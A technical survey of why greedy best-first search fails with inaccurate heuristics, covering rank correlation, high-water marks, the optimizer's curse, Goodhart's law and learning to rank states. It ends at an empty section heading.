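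The average number of states in a local minimum does not always predict the effort of greedy search. Wilt and Ruml (2012), in *When does Weighted A\* Fail?*, compared two cost rules on the sliding-tile puzzle. Greedy search works well when every move costs 1 and badly when moving tile n costs 1/n, but the average local minimum contained almost the same number of states in both cases, 2.48 in the first and 2.47 in the second.

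They had counted a region as a local minimum if the search couldn't leave it without passing through a higher estimate. A search can leave such a region and still be inside a larger one, like a small cup standing in a big one. Counting only regions that cut the search off from a goal solves this problem, but two others remain:

- A huge local minimum can be harmless. If the search can climb out through a state only slightly higher than the bottom, and few other states lie below that level, it escapes after a wasted expansion or two.
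- Many tiny ones can be ruinous. Suppose one state has a thousand successors with an estimate of 1, all of them useless, and one with an estimate of 2 that leads to the goal. Greedy search expands the thousand first.

The size of local minima still helps predict how many expansions greedy search needs. Wilt and Ruml (2014), in *Speedy versus Greedy Search*, measured every local minimum in several complete state spaces, this time counting only regions cut off from a goal. For the tiles, the expected size was 2 states with equal costs, and greedy search needed 801 expansions. With the 1/n rule, the expected size was 87 and the search needed 93,010. The Towers of Hanoi showed the same pattern, but TopSpin did not. Changing the cost rule there cut the expected size from 250 to under 3, but expansions fell only from 933 to 749.

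### Percentage error as a predictor

Users of weighted A\* often assume that a higher weight on h makes the search faster, and that greedy search is the fastest of all. In their 2012 study, Wilt and Ruml tested this assumption by running A\*, weighted A\* with six weights from 1.1 to 20, and greedy search on ten kinds of problem. The assumption held for six of them. In the other four, raising the weight helped at first and then slowed the search down, and in two of those four, greedy search expanded more states than A\*.

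They first checked whether greedy search fails when the heuristic has a high percentage error, (h\* − h)/h\*, but no cut-off in that error separates the failures from the successes. In the 2016 version of the data, the average error was 29.47% in the Towers of Hanoi, where greedy search was the best choice, and 29.49% for tiles with the 1/n rule, where it was a poor one. Tiles with equal costs had an error of 33.37% and TopSpin with a four-disk turnstile had 32.86%, but greedy search did well only on the tiles. Greedy search failed on the two problems with the highest errors, so error isn't completely uninformative.

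### Goal distance rank correlation

Wilt and Ruml looked next at order. Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, compares every pair of items:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. They define the goal distance rank correlation, or GDRC, as τ between h and d\*, where d\*(s) is the smallest number of actions that lead from s to a goal. When every action costs 1, d\* equals h\*. Otherwise the two can differ widely, as with these five states:

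| State | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to the goal, d\* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Cost to the goal, h\* | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Estimate, h | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Five states make ten pairs. The estimate reverses only D and E when the states are ranked by cost, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. When they are ranked by steps, it also puts A behind each of the other four states, although A is the closest. Five pairs are then right and five wrong, so the GDRC is 0, even though the estimate's mean error is only 0.6.

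The GDRC averages over all pairs, but a search may never have to make most of those comparisons. If these five states were on the open list together, greedy search would take B, which is a good choice. Plain τ is also not ideal for rankings with many ties, as Malte Helmert pointed out to Wilt and Ruml. Ties are common when estimates are whole numbers, and a variant called τ-b accounts for them.

The results for the ten problems were as follows.

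| Problem | Error | τ with cost | GDRC | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with momentum | 15.66% | 0.99 | 0.99 | works |
| Grid map | 25.11% | 0.95 | 0.95 | works |
| Pancake sorting | 2.41% | 0.92 | 0.92 | works |
| Towers of Hanoi, 14 disks | 29.47% | 0.83 | 0.83 | works |
| Tiles, equal costs | 33.37% | 0.55 | 0.55 | works |
| TopSpin, three-disk turnstile | 25.95% | 0.42 | 0.42 | works |
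| Tiles, 1/n costs | 29.49% | 0.49 | 0.38 | fails |
| TopSpin, four-disk turnstile | 32.86% | 0.27 | 0.27 | fails |
| City Navigation 4 4 | 37.41% | 0.62 | 0.12 | fails |
| City Navigation 3 3 | 44.51% | 0.47 | −0.03 | fails |

Wilt and Ruml invented the City Navigation problem, which has 150 cities with 150 places in each. The numbers in its name set how many nearby places each place connects to and how many nearby cities each city connects to. The heuristic is the straight-line distance to the goal. Roads within a city are short, so every place in the goal's city gets a low estimate, even if the route to the goal passes through many other places. The estimate follows path cost fairly well but has almost no relation to the number of steps, and the search must expand a node for each step on the route.

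A GDRC of about 0.4 separates the successes from the failures, which neither percentage error nor τ with cost can do. But Wilt and Ruml chose this threshold after seeing the same ten results, and the problems just below and above it are very close, at 0.38 and 0.42. Their comparisons within a single puzzle are better evidence. They tried 17 combinations of tables for the 12-disk Towers of Hanoi. Greedy search did very badly when the GDRC was below about 0.4, and above that it expanded fewer nodes on average as the GDRC rose. They found a similar trend across 462 pairs of tables for the tiles with the 1/n rule, although τ with cost was also a useful guide there.

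City Navigation 5 5, which has more connections and so more direct routes, is an important exception. The Pearson correlation between h and the number of steps was only 0.09, yet greedy search did about as well as weighted A\* with its best weight. The correlation between h and true cost was 0.95, and Wilt and Ruml conclude that greedy search can do well with an extremely accurate heuristic, whatever the heuristic's GDRC. If h = h\* and action costs are positive, greedy search goes straight to a goal. The heuristic in City Navigation 5 5 still had an average error of 31%, so it was accurate only in the sense that it followed the true cost closely.

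### Building a heuristic for greedy search

A program can also use the GDRC to design a pattern database. It begins with a table that tracks nothing, tries adding each disk or tile in turn, and keeps the addition that gives the highest GDRC. It repeats this until the table reaches its size limit or no addition raises the GDRC. To estimate the GDRC, the program searches backward from the goal to find the true number of steps for several thousand states, then computes τ on a tenth of them.

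For the sliding tiles, this method produced a table with which greedy search needed 427 expansions, the fourth-best result among the 462 possible tables and about a fortieth of the average. The backward search had to cover 1.5 million states to estimate τ well enough, compared with 10,000 for TopSpin.

In one version of TopSpin, moving an odd-numbered disk counts ten times as much toward the total as moving an even-numbered one. A\* does best with a table of the odd-numbered disks, which gives the highest estimates.

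| Table | Average estimate | Greedy expansions | A\* expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built with GDRC | 52 | 411 | 10,607 |
| Expensive disks | 94 | 961 | 411 |
| Random | 48 | 2,387 | 26,017 |

The table of expensive disks is much better for A\* but less than half as good for greedy search, which lines up the expensive disks and then has trouble escaping from a local minimum. The method does not always find the best design. In the Towers of Hanoi, it skipped one of the larger disks and produced a good table, but not the best one. In City Navigation, search with its heuristic took 1,117 expansions, compared with 2,200 for a random design and 488 for one that Wilt and Ruml chose by hand.

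All of these heuristics came from tables or geometry rather than training. They never overestimate, and most are far from perfect. The experiments show that a more accurate heuristic can make greedy search worse, but we can't tell from them how often this happens with a network trained to match h\*, which can overestimate as well as underestimate. The results do suggest training on rankings instead of distances.

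### Estimating steps instead of cost

A simpler remedy is to treat every action as costing 1 and estimate the number of steps. In the 2014 study, this cut greedy search's expansions from 93,010 to 801 for the tiles with the 1/n rule. In the Towers of Hanoi with expensive small disks, it cut them from 559,250 to 36,023, and the average plan cost also fell. But when the large disks were expensive instead, ignoring costs raised the expansions from 4,663 to 36,023.

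Wilt and Ruml use a small calculation to show why counting steps usually helps. Suppose some actions cost 1 and others cost a small amount ε, and an action never changes the estimate by more than its own cost. If the heuristic gives a state an estimate near 0 when it should be 1, the search has to take about 1/ε actions of cost ε before the estimates below that state reach 1. With two successors per state, the local minimum can contain about 2^(1/ε) states, or roughly a million for ε = 0.05. If the heuristic counts steps, one action is enough to correct the error.

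### High-water marks and real progress

The 2014 study also introduced a way to describe exactly how far greedy search has to climb. The high-water mark of a state is the highest estimate that the search must accept on its way to a goal, if it takes the path on which that maximum is lowest:

hwm(s) = min over paths from s to a goal of (max of h along the path)

Greedy search never expands a state whose estimate exceeds the start's high-water mark, because it would first reach the goal by a path whose estimates stay at or below that mark.

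*Understanding the Search Behaviour of Greedy Best-First Search* (Heusner, Keller and Helmert, 2017) uses high-water marks to determine exactly which states greedy search can expand under some tie-breaking rule. In a small example graph, the start S leads to A and B. A leads to D and E, which lead only back to A. B leads to C, and C leads to the goal G. The search can follow every edge in both directions.

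| State | S | A | D | E | B | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate h | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| High-water mark | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Greedy search expands S, then A, D and E, then B and C. Reaching D brings the search no closer to a goal, even though D has the lowest estimate so far, which some planners treat as a sign of progress. The only path from D to a goal leads back through S. Heusner and colleagues call such a region a crater, and once the search enters one, it must expand every state there before it can continue.

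S, B and C are progress states, meaning that each has a successor with a lower high-water mark than its own. After expanding a progress state, the search could discard everything on the open list except the new successors without changing which states it expands afterwards. A run of greedy search is therefore a series of separate searches, each ending at the next progress state. A program can't use this directly to save work, because it would have to know the high-water marks in advance.

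High-water marks also help explain what went wrong in the Towers of Hanoi. In one search with both tables, Wilt and Ruml saw greedy search expand a state with an estimate of 14 and, thousands of expansions later, one with an estimate of 20. The first state was therefore at least 20 moves from the goal. Raising its estimate toward the true distance would have helped, but so would lowering the estimate of 20, even though the heuristic would become less accurate. Removing the small-disk table lowers the high estimates. With the large-disk table alone, every state's high-water mark equals its own estimate, so there are no craters.

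Even with a fixed set of estimates, the number of states the search expands can vary, because many states tie. Heusner, Keller and Helmert proved in *Best-Case and Worst-Case Behavior of Greedy Best-First Search* that finding the smallest or largest possible number of expansions is NP-complete in general, even when the whole state space is known. They analyzed 764 planning tasks with the FF heuristic and computed both limits for most of them. The worst choice among tied states led to about 10 times as many expansions as the best in tasks without craters, and up to 100 times as many in tasks with them. Three standard tie-breaking rules came close to the best case in tasks without craters, but needed about 10 times the minimum number of expansions in tasks with them.

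### Why a few searches take extremely long

Search effort is closely related to the depth of the deepest local minimum. In *Local Minima, Heavy Tails, and Search Effort for GBFS*, Cohen and Beck looked at the states that a search expands between two consecutive steps of the plan it eventually finds, and measured depth as the second step's estimate minus the lowest estimate among those states. In six planning domains, the depth of the deepest local minimum had a correlation of between 0.73 and 0.98 with the logarithm of the total number of expansions, so effort grows roughly exponentially with depth. This depth can't be used to forecast effort because it is known only after the search has finished, and a longer search also has more chances to meet a deep minimum.

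Cohen and Beck used the result to explain an odd pattern from their earlier work. When a planning problem has resources to spare, greedy search solves most instances quickly, but a few take vastly longer. The distribution of effort has a heavy tail, meaning extreme cases are much more common than under a bell curve. In a set of 1,000 random delivery problems with ample resources, the median search encountered no local minimum with any depth, while the worst encountered one of depth 13. With scarce resources, the median depth was 9 and the maximum 14, so nearly all the searches were hard.

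The same thing happens on a single problem when the estimates change slightly. Cohen and Beck ran greedy search 1,000 times on one task, shifting each estimate at random by at most 5 to 10 per cent. In an easy maintenance-scheduling task, the deepest local minimum had a depth of 0 in the median run and 11 in the worst. Errors of the same size can therefore differ greatly in how much they hinder the search.

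This suggests giving up early on an unlucky run. Cohen and Beck counted how often the estimate rose from one expansion to the next, and restarted the search with new random shifts when the count passed a limit. The limit started at 16 and grew by half with each restart. In the delivery problems with ample resources, the deepest local minimum in the final, successful run was 6 instead of 13, and extremely long searches became much rarer. In the most constrained problems, restarting made the search slower, because a new run was likely to fall into another deep minimum.

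## How choosing the best-looking option turns small errors into large losses

In the Towers of Hanoi, the errors that misled greedy search followed a pattern in which states that needed more work looked better than states that needed less. Random errors can also mislead a search. A search always takes the option with the best score, and a score can be good because the option is good or because the error happens to be favorable. The more options there are, the more often the best score is due to a favorable error.

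### One right state among a hundred wrong ones

Suppose the open list of a greedy search contains 100 states that are 20 steps from the goal and one that is 19 steps away. The heuristic's estimate for the closer state is exact. Its estimate for each of the others is the true distance plus a random error, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 step, which is 5% of the distance.

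These estimates are correct on average, but the search always expands the state with the lowest score, and the lowest of 100 such scores is about 17.5. About 16% of the wrong states have an error below −1 and therefore score below 19, so the search expands all of them before the right state.

| Wrong states | Lowest score among them (average) | Number ahead of the right state (average) | Chance that the right state is first |
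|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 0.16 | 84% |
| 4 | 19.0 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 10 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 18% |
| 100 | 17.5 | 16 | 1 in 32 million |
| 1,000 | 16.8 | 159 | practically zero |

The heuristic is equally accurate in every row. Only the number of competitors changes.

Expanding a wrong state also adds its successors to the list. If each wrong state has ten successors, all one step farther from the goal, about 2.3% of them will also score below 19. With 100 wrong states, that raises the number of wasted expansions from about 16 to about 20. The waste stays small here because the successors are farther from the goal while the errors stay the same size.

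Adding the same kind of error to the right state raises the average number of wrong states ranked ahead of it from 16 to 24. But it also lets the right state rank first about 8% of the time, because the error sometimes makes that state look better than it is.

The errors in this example are independent. That is unlikely with a neural network, which tends to make similar mistakes on similar states. At the opposite extreme, all 100 wrong states share a single error. The search then expands none of them 84% of the time and all of them the other 16%. The average is still 16 wrong states expanded, but most searches are quick and a few are very slow.

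### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know this effect from choices between investments or projects. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name and showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In a search, the best score is the lowest, so the same mathematics applies with the signs reversed.

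*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is actually best.

1. A's estimate minus A's true value is at least A's estimate minus B's true value, because B is truly at least as good as A.
2. That difference is at least B's estimate minus B's true value, because A's estimate is at least as high as B's.
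3. B's estimate is unbiased, so this last difference averages zero. A's estimate is therefore too high on average, or at best correct.

If all the options are equally good and their errors are independent, the overestimate depends only on the number of options. Smith and Winkler found that it averages 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. For 30 options it is about 2, according to a passage from Russell and Norvig's textbook quoted in the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. For 100 it is 2.5, which is why the lowest score above was 17.5 instead of 20. The overestimate is smaller if the errors are positively correlated, as they may be when several estimates depend on the same uncertain assumption.

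Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the value most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth 8 dollars, where the average winning bid was 10.01 dollars. It also reports that bidders made some profit when three or four took part but lost money when six or seven did.

Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that a person may make the best choice available and still be too optimistic about how it will turn out. If three projects are equally good, picking the one with the highest estimate leads to disappointment, but neither of the others would have been better. Optimism in itself is also harmless to a greedy search, because the search picks the state with the lowest score whether that score is 17.5 or 20.

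### Why correcting the estimates may not help

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain and combine it with what was known beforehand. When the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

corrected = m + w·(estimate − m), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

where m is the average true value, τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ is that of the errors. The noisier the estimate, the smaller w is and the closer the corrected estimate moves to the average.

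This removes the bias, but if σ is the same for every state, so is w, and the states stay in the same order. Greedy search therefore expands the same states as before. *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly shows that in experiments comparing several treatments, the best correction depends on whether the aim is to estimate the winner's value or to avoid choosing a worse treatment.

The correction can change how the options rank when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine can be off by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest of them reads 60. Each of these nine boxes contains 45 coins, so anyone who picks the highest label gets five fewer coins than the exactly labelled box holds.

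*Decision System Engineering* describes the same effect in hiring, where a fixed cut-off on raw scores admits too many people from the group whose scores are noisier. In the search example, suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1 in familiar states and 2 in unfamiliar ones, and that both kinds are 20 steps from the goal. An unfamiliar state is about twice as likely as a familiar one to score below 19, but about 50 times as likely to score below 17. Even if few states are unfamiliar, they can therefore fill the front of the open list. Correcting for this would require the typical size of the error in each state, but a network trained with squared error outputs only the estimate.

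### When a few errors are very large

So far the errors have followed a bell curve, where large errors are extremely rare. Heavy-tailed distributions, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, produce them much more often, even when the standard deviation is the same. The t distribution used here is scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how often a wrong state ranks ahead of the right one, whose estimate is exact.

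| How much farther the wrong state is from the goal | Bell curve | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 in 6 | 1 in 11 |
| 3 steps | 1 in 740 | 1 in 140 |
| 5 steps | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 620 |

Heavy tails do less harm when the wrong states are only one step farther away, since more of the errors are small. But they make far more of the much worse states look good. With 10,000 wrong states at a distance of 20, the lowest score is typically about 16 with bell-curve errors and 5.5 with heavy-tailed errors. Both heuristics have a mean squared error of 1, so that measure doesn't show the difference.

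In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the general problem. They write a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an independent error, and examine the correlation between M and G among the options with the highest M.

- With a normal goal and a normal error, the correlation falls toward zero, but extremely slowly.
- If the goal is bounded and the error follows an exponential distribution, further selection eventually stops making any difference. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law.
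- If the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, a type of heavy tail, the correlation turns negative. Harder selection then makes the outcome worse, until it is no better than a random pick. They call this a strong Goodhart's law.

How far we can safely select can depend heavily on the distribution of the errors. Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.99 with a bounded goal. If the errors are normal, then by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb the measure stays useful until we select roughly the top 2 in 100 billion options. If the errors follow a power law, they advise against selecting fewer than the top 14%, and we would need a correlation of 0.99995 to select the top 1% safely. When the goal also has a heavy tail, they found that the harm starts much later, or not at all if the goal's tail is heavier than the errors'.

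Thomas and Kwa explain in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) that a very high score needs a high true value, a large error or some of both. If value and error both follow bell curves, each further step from the mean is much less likely than the last. Fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. An extreme score therefore most likely combines a moderately high value with a moderately large error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score is more likely to come from one huge error than from two moderate contributions.

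*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for someone who accepts any option that scores above a threshold. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the accepted options back to that of a random option. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit as the threshold rises.

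Both results assume that the error is independent of the true value, an assumption that Thomas and Kwa expect to fail in practice. Distances to a goal also cannot be negative. A program can raise negative estimates to zero so that no state looks closer than the goal itself, but a state 500 steps away with an estimate of zero will still go to the front of the list.

### The same small error at every step

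In reinforcement learning, a program often has to act immediately instead of searching. It uses a value function V(s), which estimates the total future reward from state s. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A greedy policy takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and γ times the estimated value of the next state.

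Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, asked whether small errors in V could lead to arbitrarily bad performance. Building on a 1987 result by Dimitri Bertsekas, they proved that they cannot. If the estimate is within ε of the true optimal value in every state, the greedy policy loses at most

2γε/(1 − γ)

compared with an optimal policy. For γ = 0.9 this is 18 times ε, and for γ = 0.99 it is 198 times.

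An error of ε in the value of the next state changes the apparent value of an action by γε. The policy may overrate a bad action by that much and underrate a good one by the same amount, so it can choose an action up to 2γε worse than the best. It can repeat this mistake at every later step, so the total loss can reach 2γε·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ).

A task with two states can reach this limit. In the first state, the program can stay and receive a reward of −2γε, or move to the second state and receive a reward of 0. Nothing more happens in the second state, so both states have a true value of 0, and the best action in the first state is to leave. Suppose the estimate is +ε for the first state and −ε for the second.

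| Action | Immediate reward | Discounted estimate of the next state | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | −2γε | +γε | −γε |
| Leave | 0 | −γε | −γε |

The two actions look equal. If the policy breaks the tie by staying, it returns to the same state with the same estimates and stays forever. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it loses 1.98 at each step, for a discounted total of 198. The result doesn't depend on the tie. If staying lost 1.97 per step, it would look strictly better than leaving, and the total loss would be 197.

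*Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) suggests that the bound is probably loose. That may be true of most tasks, but this example shows that nobody can lower the bound without assuming more about the task or the errors. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends the bound to programs that also take risk into account.

The damage comes from the difference between the two errors. If both estimates were too high by ε, each action would look γε better than it is, and the policy would leave immediately. In a related bound for programs that repeatedly update their own estimates, *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2012) therefore measures error as the largest error minus the smallest, so an error that all states share counts as zero.

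These self-updating programs can fail in a similar way. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes a row of numbered states in which the program can either move down one state without penalty or make the worse choice of staying put. In each round of updates, a small error makes the two choices look equally good in just one state, and this is enough to reach the worst case in the long run. Bertsekas, in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, warns that such programs may also oscillate between poor policies. He says simple examples had already documented this problem, but researchers seemed to worry little about it.

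Nobody can calculate ε in practice, because that would require knowing the true values. Singh and Yee suggest instead measuring how much each estimate differs from the one that a single step of lookahead would give. If this difference is at most δ everywhere, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ), and the loss is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99, that bound is 19,800 times δ, so even a small δ gives only a very weak guarantee.

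### What the bound means for search

The bound limits lost reward, but a small loss of reward can still mean complete failure. Singh and Yee give the example of a task whose only purpose is to reach a goal. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and is 100 steps away. With γ = 0.9, its value at the start is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses no more than that.

The bound also doesn't limit search effort. Greedy best-first search keeps the other states on its open list and remembers which ones it has expanded, so it can't repeat the same mistake in the same state forever, as the staying policy does. Instead, an error causes extra expansions, and their number depends on how many other states look better than the right one, which the formula doesn't include.

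In ordinary planning problems there is no discount at all, so γ = 1. The bound is then infinite and gives no guarantee.

### The gap between the best action and the next best

An error matters only if it changes the choice. Suppose the best action in some state is worth 10 and the second best is worth 8. If each estimate is off by less than 1, the best action's estimate is still above 9 and all the others are below 9. In general, errors smaller than half the gap in value between the best and second-best actions can't change the choice.

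*Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) combines this with the earlier argument. In its simplest case, a greedy choice loses at most twice the error in the action values, and loses nothing in states where the gap exceeds a certain threshold.

When the options' true values are close together, choosing the wrong one is likely but loses little. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1.

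| Gap between neighboring options | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

A wrong choice loses either one or two times the gap. The average loss is therefore 0 when there is no gap, at least 0.27 when the gap is 1, and at most about 0.12 when it is 3. For a single choice, the average loss is largest when the gap is about as large as the typical error. The overestimate, by contrast, is largest when the options are equal and the choice doesn't matter.

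Choosing wrongly between two nearly equal actions does far more damage when the program repeats the mistake. Suppose a goal is worth 1, the program is 20 steps away, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Going straight there is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818. Taking one step back first wastes two steps and lowers this to about 0.802, a gap of 0.016. An error of 0.01 in each action value, little more than 1%, can make stepping back look better. If the program steps back only once, it loses 0.016. But if it steps back every time it returns to the same state, it never reaches the goal and loses the full 0.818.

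With no discount, this can happen even if the values are perfect. Consider a chess program that scores each move by the probability of winning with best play afterwards. In an overwhelmingly won position, dozens of moves may keep the win, all with a true value of 1. The values don't favor moves that bring checkmate closer, so the program can shuffle its pieces until the game is drawn, even though each move is optimal according to the true values. If the values come from a network, its tiny errors determine which of those moves the program plays.

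Estimates of distance don't have this problem. If every action costs 1, a successor on a shortest path is one step closer to the goal than the current state, while any other successor is at least as far from the goal as the current state. These distances differ by at least one step, so if every estimate is off by less than half a step, greedy search follows a shortest path to the goal.

Keeping the error below half a step is a strict requirement, because rounding such an estimate to the nearest whole number would give h\* exactly. It also becomes harder to meet as the distance grows, since half a step is 2.5% of a distance of 20 but only 0.25% of 200. A heuristic with an error of 1% can therefore be reliable near the goal and still put neighboring states in the wrong order farther away.

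### Whether Goodhart's law is the right name

Greedy search with noisy estimates fits the regressional variant of Goodhart's law well, because picking the state with the lowest score also selects for error. Thomas and Kwa place their own model under this variant. The estimate is still useful, though the variant's name may suggest otherwise. In the first example, the right state still ranks ahead of 84 of the 100 wrong ones, and when errors follow a bell curve, a lower score still means a shorter expected distance.

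Unfamiliar states fit the extremal variant because a search reaches many states that the training labels don't cover, and the relation between the estimate and the true distance may be quite different there. In practice the two variants are hard to separate, because if the errors are larger in unfamiliar states, picking the lowest score will favor those states.

The name fits the other cases less well. In the staying example, the policy compares only two actions, and the loss is large because the policy repeats one mistake. When A\* searches with an almost perfect estimate, all non-goal states can have the same error, and then the error doesn't affect which of them has the lowest score. A\* also still returns an optimal plan, so the error only adds search effort.

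Goodhart's original warning was about a pattern that collapses under pressure. A search doesn't put that kind of pressure on its heuristic, because the estimates stay the same however long the search runs; only the states it compares change. The warning applies more directly when training changes a system to raise its score, as with language models that over-optimize a reward model.

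## Learning to rank states instead of estimating distances

A search uses its estimates only to decide which open state to expand next, so a program can try to learn that order directly instead of learning how far each state is from a goal. Chrestien and colleagues trace the idea to Xu, Fern and Yoon, who in 2009 learned ranking functions for beam search, a method that keeps only a fixed number of promising states. In 2016, Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez applied the idea to greedy best-first search. They scored each state with a weighted set of hand-designed features and trained the weights to raise the rank correlation between the scores and the true order. But Hao, Trevizan and colleagues point out in *Guiding GBFS through Learned Pairwise Rankings* (2024) that this training compared only states within a plan, so it never included the states that a search has to reject.

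### The definition of a perfect ranking

Chrestien and colleagues asked how a search must order states to avoid wasting any expansions. To find an optimal plan of l actions, a search must expand every state on the plan except the goal, so it expands at least l states. They call a search strictly optimally efficient if it expands only those states.

A heuristic is a perfect ranking for a problem if it leads the search directly along some optimal plan. This means that at each step, when the search has expanded only the plan's earlier states, the plan's next state has a strictly lower score than every other state on the open list. The score is α·g + β·h, so whether a heuristic is a perfect ranking depends on the α and β of the search that uses it.

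Suppose the optimal plan leads from the start S through P1 and P2 to the goal G. Expanding S also generates X1 and X2, and expanding P1 also generates Y1 and Y2. Every action costs 1 and can be undone. The definition then gives ten conditions on the score f.

| After expanding | Also on the open list | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| S | X1, X2 | f(P1) is lower than both |
| P1 | X1, X2, Y1, Y2 | f(P2) is lower than all four |
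| P2 | X1, X2, Y1, Y2 | f(G) is lower than all four |

No condition compares two states on the plan, because only one of them is on the open list at a time. This permits some very strange estimates:

| State | P1 | P2 | G | X1 | X2 | Y1 | Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimate | 50 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 75 | 200 |

These estimates are too high by 87 on average. They rise as the search moves from P1 to P2, and the goal has an estimate of 60 instead of 0. But all ten conditions hold for both A\* and greedy search, so both go straight to the goal in three expansions.

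Chrestien and colleagues prove that a search is strictly optimally efficient if and only if its heuristic is a perfect ranking, a theorem they call trivial. If the next state of the plan always has the lowest score, the search always takes it and never leaves the plan. Conversely, if the search never leaves the plan, that state must always have had the lowest score. The definition requires a strictly lower score because, with a tie, the search might stay on the plan only by luck.

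The true distance h\* often fails this test for A\*, because A\* then gives every state on every optimal plan the same score. A perfect ranking has to favor one optimal plan over others that are equally good. Computing such a ranking is also as hard as finding a solution, since anyone who has the ranking can follow it to the goal without searching. In hard domains, a fast network can therefore only approximate it.

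For greedy search, a perfect ranking may not exist if the heuristic has to be 0 at goals and can't be negative. Chrestien and colleagues give an example in which one action reaches the goal at a cost of 9, while another route takes two actions that cost 1 each. Greedy search takes the goal off the list at once and returns the plan with cost 9. They suggest defining a perfect ranking for greedy search by the plan that needs the fewest expansions, instead of the lowest-cost plan.

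### Turning the conditions into a loss

To train a heuristic this way, a program takes a solved problem, expands the states on its plan, and records the open list after each expansion. Let p be the next state of the plan and q any other state on the list. Chrestien and colleagues define

r(p, q) = α·(g(p) − g(q)) + β·(h(p) − h(q))

which is positive when the two states are in the wrong order. The most direct loss would count the pairs for which r is positive. But a small change in the network's parameters usually leaves this count unchanged, so the count gives the training algorithm no direction in which to improve. They therefore minimize a smooth substitute, the logistic loss:

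loss = Σ log(1 + e^r(p, q))

The pair adds 0.13 to the loss if p scores 2 lower than q, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if p scores 2 higher. Setting α = β = 1 gives the loss for A\*, and setting α = 0 and β = 1 gives the loss for greedy search.

The choice matters because an order that works well for greedy search can work badly for A\*. In the tree above, suppose that h is 1 at P1, 0.9 at P2 and 1.5 at X1. Greedy search expands P1 and then P2. A\* adds the cost so far to h, which gives 2.9 for P2 and 2.5 for X1. It therefore expands X1 before P2.

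When all actions cost the same, a perfect ranking for A\* is also perfect for greedy search. The next state of the plan is at least as deep as any other state on the open list, so its g is at least as high. If its g + h is the lowest, its h must be the lowest too.

A five-by-five grid illustrates the kind of values this loss produces. An agent must get from the top right corner to the bottom left, moving only left or down. There are 70 possible routes, each 8 steps long. Chrestien and colleagues trained a table of 25 values on only one of them, which goes left along the top row and then down.

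| Steps taken | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Learned value | −31 | −77 | −132 | −192 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learned values decrease along the top row, where the agent has a choice at each step, and the squares just below get values of up to 192. The left column allows only one possible move, so its values stay at their initial 0, as do those of the 12 squares that the search never reaches. A\* with this table expands only states on the route.

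Training on several plans for the same problem can create conflicts. If one plan starts with a move left and another with a move down, each trains the network to rank the state after its own first move ahead of the other. The loss can't reach zero, and the two states end up tied. This did no harm in the grid, because both states led to optimal plans. With all 70 routes in the training set, the values roughly followed the true distance, and A\* still made no unnecessary expansions.

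### Why ranking might be easier to learn

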